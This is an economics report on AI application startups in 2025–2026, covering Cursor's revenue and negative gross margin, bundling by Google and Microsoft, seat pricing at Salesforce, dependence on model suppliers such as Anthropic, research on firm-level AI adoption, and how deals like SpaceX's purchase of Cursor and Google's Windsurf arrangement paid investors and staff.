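Reports of Cursor's revenue differ because they count different things. Amplifying, which ranks programming tools, takes the $4 billion figure from Forbes. Reuters put Cursor's annualised revenue from businesses at $2.6 billion that same month, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026). Both figures can be right if businesses supplied about 65 percent of the total, which is close to Sacra's estimate of 60 percent for large companies.

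Cursor spent about $1.23 serving customers for every dollar of revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, a gross margin of −23 percent, according to The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin*. At an annual revenue run rate of $2 billion, that is a loss of $460 million a year before paying programmers. The biggest losses came from individual developers on subscriptions who used far more computing than they paid for, and much of that spending went to Anthropic, according to Newcomer. Business contracts, which charge partly by use, did much better. The blogger ethanding's *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption* adds that Cursor had a small positive margin for at least its first year, so the losses came as the company grew.

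Some startups make their gross margins look better by recording part of their inference bill as marketing, The Information reports. For example, a startup that takes in $100 and spends $80 on inference, including $30 for free trials, would have a gross margin of 20 percent if it counted the whole bill and 50 percent if it recorded the $30 as marketing.

Cursor's margin was low even for a fast-growing AI startup. Bessemer Venture Partners, which invests in such companies, found in *The State of AI 2025* that the fastest-growing ones had gross margins of about 25 percent, while a slower-growing group had about 60 percent.

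### Software shares in 2026

Early in 2026, investors sold software shares heavily in what the press called the "SaaS apocalypse". SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent over the internet. Herbert (2026) reports in the Financial Times that the selling sped up after Anthropic released tools that made complicated legal, sales and marketing work easier.

IGV, a fund of American software shares, rose 41 percent between April 13 and October 12, according to *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026). That left it only 5 percent up for the year, so it must have fallen by about a quarter before April 13. A Nasdaq 100 index fund rose 21 percent over the same six months.

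In November investors turned against chipmakers instead. By late that month, the software and chip companies in the S&P 500 were both slightly down for the year, though software had fallen less. Performance varied widely between individual companies.

| Company | What it sells | Share price in 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Computer security | +89% |
| CrowdStrike | Computer security | +72% |
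| Salesforce | Sales and customer-service software | down more than 30% |
| Adobe | Design software | down more than 30% |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | −58% |

Herbert attributes the security companies' gains to fear of AI-assisted break-ins. Investors also decided that firms with many customers and private data were safer than they had thought.

These share prices reflect investors' forecasts, which changed twice in a year. Ehsan thinks most of the rebound came from investors paying more for much the same expected profits, since profit growth at software firms rarely speeds up that quickly. Salesforce's revenue grew by about 10 percent in its latest full year, so the fall in its share price reflects losses that investors expect rather than losses it has already suffered.

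### Bundling AI with what customers already have

Google charged businesses $20 a month per user for its Gemini assistant, on top of its Workspace office programs, until January 2025, when it included Gemini in the standard plan and raised that plan's price from $12 to $14. A startup selling an assistant for $20 a month then had to convince Google's customers that it was worth ten times the extra $2 they paid for Gemini.

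Google may not have lost revenue by charging every customer $2 for the assistant instead of charging $20 to the few who want it. The $2 charge brings in more as long as fewer than one customer in ten would have paid the $20. Google does have to pay for inference for customers who would never have bought the assistant, but that is easier now that each answer costs so little.

Microsoft's results suggest that most office workers would not have bought an AI assistant sold separately. Microsoft charged businesses an extra $30 per user per month for Copilot, and in January 2026 it reported 15 million paid Copilot users among more than 450 million business users of its office programs, or about 3 percent. For households, Microsoft followed Google in adding its assistant to existing plans and raising their price. Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that the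 company had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million subscribers.

Incumbents have an advantage even when they charge separately for AI. Their customers' data, access permissions and audit records are already in their software, and Ehsan points out that an incumbent can add AI to an existing contract, while a challenger has to win a new one. Salesforce's AI agents, which answer customers' questions and carry out tasks, had a run rate of about $800 million in early 2026. That was several times Sierra's, but Salesforce's agents also do work outside customer service, and they accounted for only 2 percent of its total revenue.

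Bundling works best when the included product is good enough. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had Microsoft's sales force behind it and 4.7 million paying subscribers in January 2026. Many programmers still left it for Cursor, because a better tool saves an expensive employee a lot of time.

### Charging by the seat when AI does the work

Most business software firms charge by the seat, a monthly fee for each employee who uses the program. If AI does the work of several employees, the customer needs fewer seats even if the program has improved. Ehsan attributes the spring sell-off to fear that this will happen.

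AI agents can lower Salesforce's costs but also reduce its revenue, because it charges customers for each user. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said AI agents had let the company cut its own support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. A customer that made the same cut would need about 4,000 fewer seats. At the list price of $175 per seat a month for a common version of Salesforce's customer-service program, Salesforce would lose about $8.4 million a year in revenue.

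Salesforce first priced its AI agents at $2 a conversation. To recover the $8.4 million in lost seat revenue, it would need 4.2 million conversations a year, or about 1,050 for each job the customer cut. That is four or five per working day, fewer than most support workers handle, so charging per conversation can bring in more than the seats did.

Salesforce could lose the sale of the agent to another firm. Intercom, a smaller maker of customer-service software, charges 99 cents for each conversation its agent resolves, and the agent also works inside Salesforce's program. If the customer chooses Intercom's agent, Salesforce loses the $8.4 million and gains nothing. The efficiency effect then outweighs the replacement effect, because the seats disappear whether or not Salesforce sells agents. Competition also limits what Salesforce can charge. At 99 cents each, it would need to resolve 8.5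 million conversations to make up the $8.4 million.

Salesforce has since added other ways to pay, including 10 cents for each action an agent takes. Many of its customers still pay per seat, often on contracts of several years, so a fall in seats would reduce its revenue gradually. Intuit's shares fell furthest even though it charges mainly for tax returns and business subscriptions. Its investors more likely fear that people will ask a general AI system to do their taxes.

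### Suppliers that compete with their customers

An application startup depends on a model developer that can raise prices, cut off access or sell a competing product. All three have happened in the market for programming tools.

Cursor opened to the public in March 2023 and soon became one of Anthropic's largest customers. In a history of Cursor for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Bao cites an employee familiar with the figures who said that Cursor's purchases once made up 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Before Anthropic released its own programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic executives privately assured Cursor's managers that the agent was more of a research project than a major product.

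Claude Code and Cursor both reached a run rate of $1 billion in November 2025. By February 2026 Claude Code was at $2.5 billion, about $0.5 billion more than Cursor, although Cursor had started two years earlier. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, passed 3 million weekly users in April.

Cursor also had reason to worry about its supply. In June 2025 Anthropic had cut most of the direct access to its models that Windsurf, another programming startup, relied on, while Windsurf was negotiating a sale to OpenAI. That same month Cursor changed its $20 plan so that heavy users of expensive models used up their allowance sooner. Many received unexpected charges, and Cursor apologised and offered refunds. A startup that sells a flat subscription but pays for each token can lose money when its customers use more, even if the model developer doesn't raise its prices.

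On January 5, 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told staff that the company had to develop its own models. Cursor built its Composer series on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi. Bao reports that Cursor said more than 85 percent of the work in the May version was its own. Sacra credits Composer and the routing of more requests to cheaper models for Cursor's move to a slightly positive gross margin. The open-weight model gave Cursor an alternative supplier, which improves a startup's terms in the bargaining model.

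Despite competition from Claude Code, Cursor's run rate roughly doubled between February and June 2026, because spending on programming tools was rising fast enough for both. But Cursor now depended more on Anthropic than Anthropic did on Cursor. Cursor's customers still expected the product to include Claude, and Anthropic could lose Cursor's business without much harm. Even if Cursor had paid Anthropic all of its revenue at the June rate, the payments would have come to $1 billion a quarter, or 6 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

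*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) offers a theory of when an application can do without the leading model. In the theory, each application picks one AI model, and users go to whichever application serves them best. Suppose there are two applications, two models and two equally large groups of users, with a score for how well each model serves each group.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | What the applications choose |
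|---|---|---|---|
| First market: group A / group B | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.95 | Both choose model 2 |
| Second market: group A / group B | 0.90 / 0.35 | 0.85 / 0.80 | One chooses model 1, the other model 2 |

Model 2 is better by an average of 0.20 in both markets. In the first market it is better for everyone, so both applications need it. In the second, an application can do well by using model 1 and serving only group A.

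The theory leaves out prices, but it suggests when a supplier has pricing power. If one AI developer's model is best for nearly all programmers, every programming tool needs it and the developer can charge more for it. If some programmers care more about speed and price than about performance on the hardest tasks, a tool can serve them with a cheaper model. Cursor seems to have found such customers for its Composer model. It says that programmers liked the model's low price and quick answers, and that rising AI bills had made price matter more to their employers.

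The legal AI startup Harvey faces a weaker version of the same problem. It rents models from developers whose general assistants can also review contracts, and Anthropic's legal tools were among those that set off the sell-off in software shares. But law firms also pay for safeguards around confidential documents and links to their own files, which a model developer would have to build for each profession.

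### Who businesses say they pay

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that companies spent $19 billion on AI applications in 2025. Startups took 63 percent of that spending, up from 36 percent in 2024. The estimate draws partly on a survey of about 500 American decision-makers. Startups' share was highest in finance and operations, at 91 percent, and was 71 percent in product development and engineering. Incumbents kept 56 percent of spending on AI infrastructure.

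Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic and owns stakes in many AI startups, so it benefits if buyers and other investors think startups are winning. Its definitions also favor startups, because the $19 billion includes general assistants such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude, whose sellers own their models. Startups that rent models and compete with both incumbents and model developers therefore have a smaller share than 63 percent.

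Bundling makes the incumbents' share look smaller too. When Google includes Gemini in a $14 plan, a survey of AI spending may count only $2 of that, or nothing, even if the customer uses Gemini instead of a startup's $20 product. The survey also measures revenue, not profit. At a gross margin of 25 percent, the startups' $12 billion in revenue would yield $3 billion in gross profit. At Salesforce's margin, the incumbents' $7 billion would yield $5.5 billion, though their AI products probably have lower margins than their older software.

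Even so, the direction of the change is probably right, since Cursor and its rivals grew very fast in 2025. Startups' share is also higher than the 54 percent of growth they took in cloud software, but the cloud figure covers twenty years and includes only companies that survived to go public.

### Which firms gain from using AI

More firms buy applications than sell them, and AI may help some buyers at the expense of others. Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson studied this in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), which follows American listed companies from 2010 to 2018, before generative AI. They used résumés and job advertisements to measure the share of each company's staff who had AI skills.

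Companies whose AI share rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between firms) more than others' had about 20 percent more growth in sales over the eight years and 18 percent more in employment. The growth came from new products, and sales per worker did not improve. It occurred mainly in companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Because successful companies might simply hire more AI specialists, the economists also compared companies by their earlier hiring links with universities strong in AI research, and found similar results.

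In 2015 a company had to employ specialists to use AI, which was easier for large companies. Today a ten-person firm can rent the same model as a bank. Large firms still seem to gain more, at least in Europe. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) studied more than 12,000 European companies in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*. To separate the effect of AI from the quality of the firms that adopt it, they matched each company to similar American firms and used the American firms' adoption to estimate the effect. AI raised output per worker by about 4 percent, mostly in medium and large companies, with no sign of job cuts. Companies that spent more on training and software gained more, and small firms can seldom afford as much of either.

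Incumbents differ from startups in age as well as size, though. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses census data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Companies that adopted AI became less productive at first, by 1.3 percentage points in the simplest comparison and by much more after adjusting for which firms adopt. Older companies lost the most, partly because they dropped management routines that had worked well, such as tracking production targets. This resembles the conflict between old and new methods that Henderson and Clark found in chip equipment. Firms that had adopted AI earlier did better over time. Most of the AI in the study was not generative.

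Generative AI's effects on whole companies are still hard to see. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of firms used AI, and younger firms used it more, but over 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. The executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years. Their estimates are rough, and a firm's accounts would not show a gain that competition had passed on to its customers.

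*Mapping AI into Production* (2026) provides the best evidence on new firms, from a randomised experiment with 515 startups. Kim, Kim and Koning showed a random group of founders how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. These founders' startups found 44 percent more uses for AI than the rest, earned about 1.9 times as much revenue and wanted about 40 percent less outside investment. If founders need less money, more of them can start firms. The experiment was too short to show whether the startups took customers from older firms, and revenue among young startups varies so much that a few successes can move the average.

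### How startups end, and who is paid

An application startup can stay independent, sell itself, or let a large firm hire its best people and license its technology. Founders, investors, staff and customers fare very differently in each case.

If a startup stays independent, the value of its owners' shares depends on later profits or on what buyers will pay. Harvey was valued at $11 billion in March 2026, about 58 times its revenue run rate three months earlier. Its early investors and employees could sell some shares privately at such a price, but most of the $11 billion has not been paid to anyone. If several startups sell similar legal tools, competition may shift much of the value to law firms and their clients.

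When a startup is acquired, its contracts with investors determine who is paid first. Venture capitalists usually have a liquidation preference, which lets them take their money back before the founders and staff are paid. Suppose investors put $100 million into a startup for 40 percent of its shares, and it sells for $120 million. The investors take $100 million instead of the $48 million their shares would bring, and the founders and staff divide the remaining $20 million. If it sells for $1 billion, the investors' shares bring them $400 million, so they take that, and the founders and staff get $600 million.

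Cursor's sale was of the second kind. In April 2026 SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, got the right to buy it for $60 billion and would owe $10 billion if it declined. SpaceX completed the purchase on August 14 with its own shares. Investors who had bought in at a $29.3 billion valuation the previous November doubled their money in nine months, although the business had barely begun to cover the cost of serving its customers.

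Nordqvist reports that Cursor's existing shares and vested stock awards became 391 million SpaceX shares, about 3 percent of SpaceX. SpaceX also took over 29 million unvested awards and 44 million options, which pay out only if staff meet the existing terms, usually by staying at the company. SpaceX's existing shareholders bore the cost of the deal because they now own a smaller share of the company.

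Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of January, so it was not about to fail, but it lacked the computing power to train its own models. SpaceX's AI division spent $15.8 billion on equipment in the second quarter alone, a rate that would have used up Cursor's cash in about sixteen days. Cursor (2026) told customers that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. SpaceX gained a product that programmers already used and data from their work, which could help its own models. On the day the deal closed, Elon Musk told Cursor's staff that the AI division had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*.

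SpaceX was established in rockets and satellite internet but had entered AI only in February 2026, when it bought Musk's company xAI. Its purchase of Cursor therefore doesn't show an older software firm absorbing a startup. SpaceX also leases computing power to Cursor's rival Anthropic. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that leases and other sales raised revenue at SpaceX's AI division from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. SpaceX did not disclose Cursor's share, but at its June run rate, Cursor would have added only about $0.5 billion in the seven weeks that SpaceX owned it.

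On December 1 SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build, after its own models. Ehsan (2026) writes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models, and that a competitor's decision about access to its models could now determine whether the purchase pays off. A buyer that owns a model doesn't have to rely on a supplier, but it may lose customers who wanted a choice of models.

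Windsurf is an example of the third outcome. OpenAI's plan to buy it for about $3 billion fell through in July 2025. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire about 40 people, including its chief executive, a co-founder and some of its researchers. According to press reports, about half the money went to Windsurf's investors and half to pay the people Google hired. Google did not buy the company, which kept its product, customers, remaining cash and some 250 other employees.

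Days later another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. It said every employee would share in the proceeds, and it waived the minimum period they had to work before earning their shares. By November Google had released its own programming tool, Antigravity, developed by the team it had hired.

A large firm can complete such a deal in days, while regulators may take months to review a merger. Microsoft had used a similar arrangement in March 2024, when it paid the AI startup Inflection about $650 million and hired most of its staff. Britain's competition authority decided that it could review the deal as a merger, then cleared it. Investors usually recover their money in these deals, and the hired employees may do better than in an ordinary sale. Employees who are not hired can lose most of the value of their shares unless another buyer steps in, as Cognition did.
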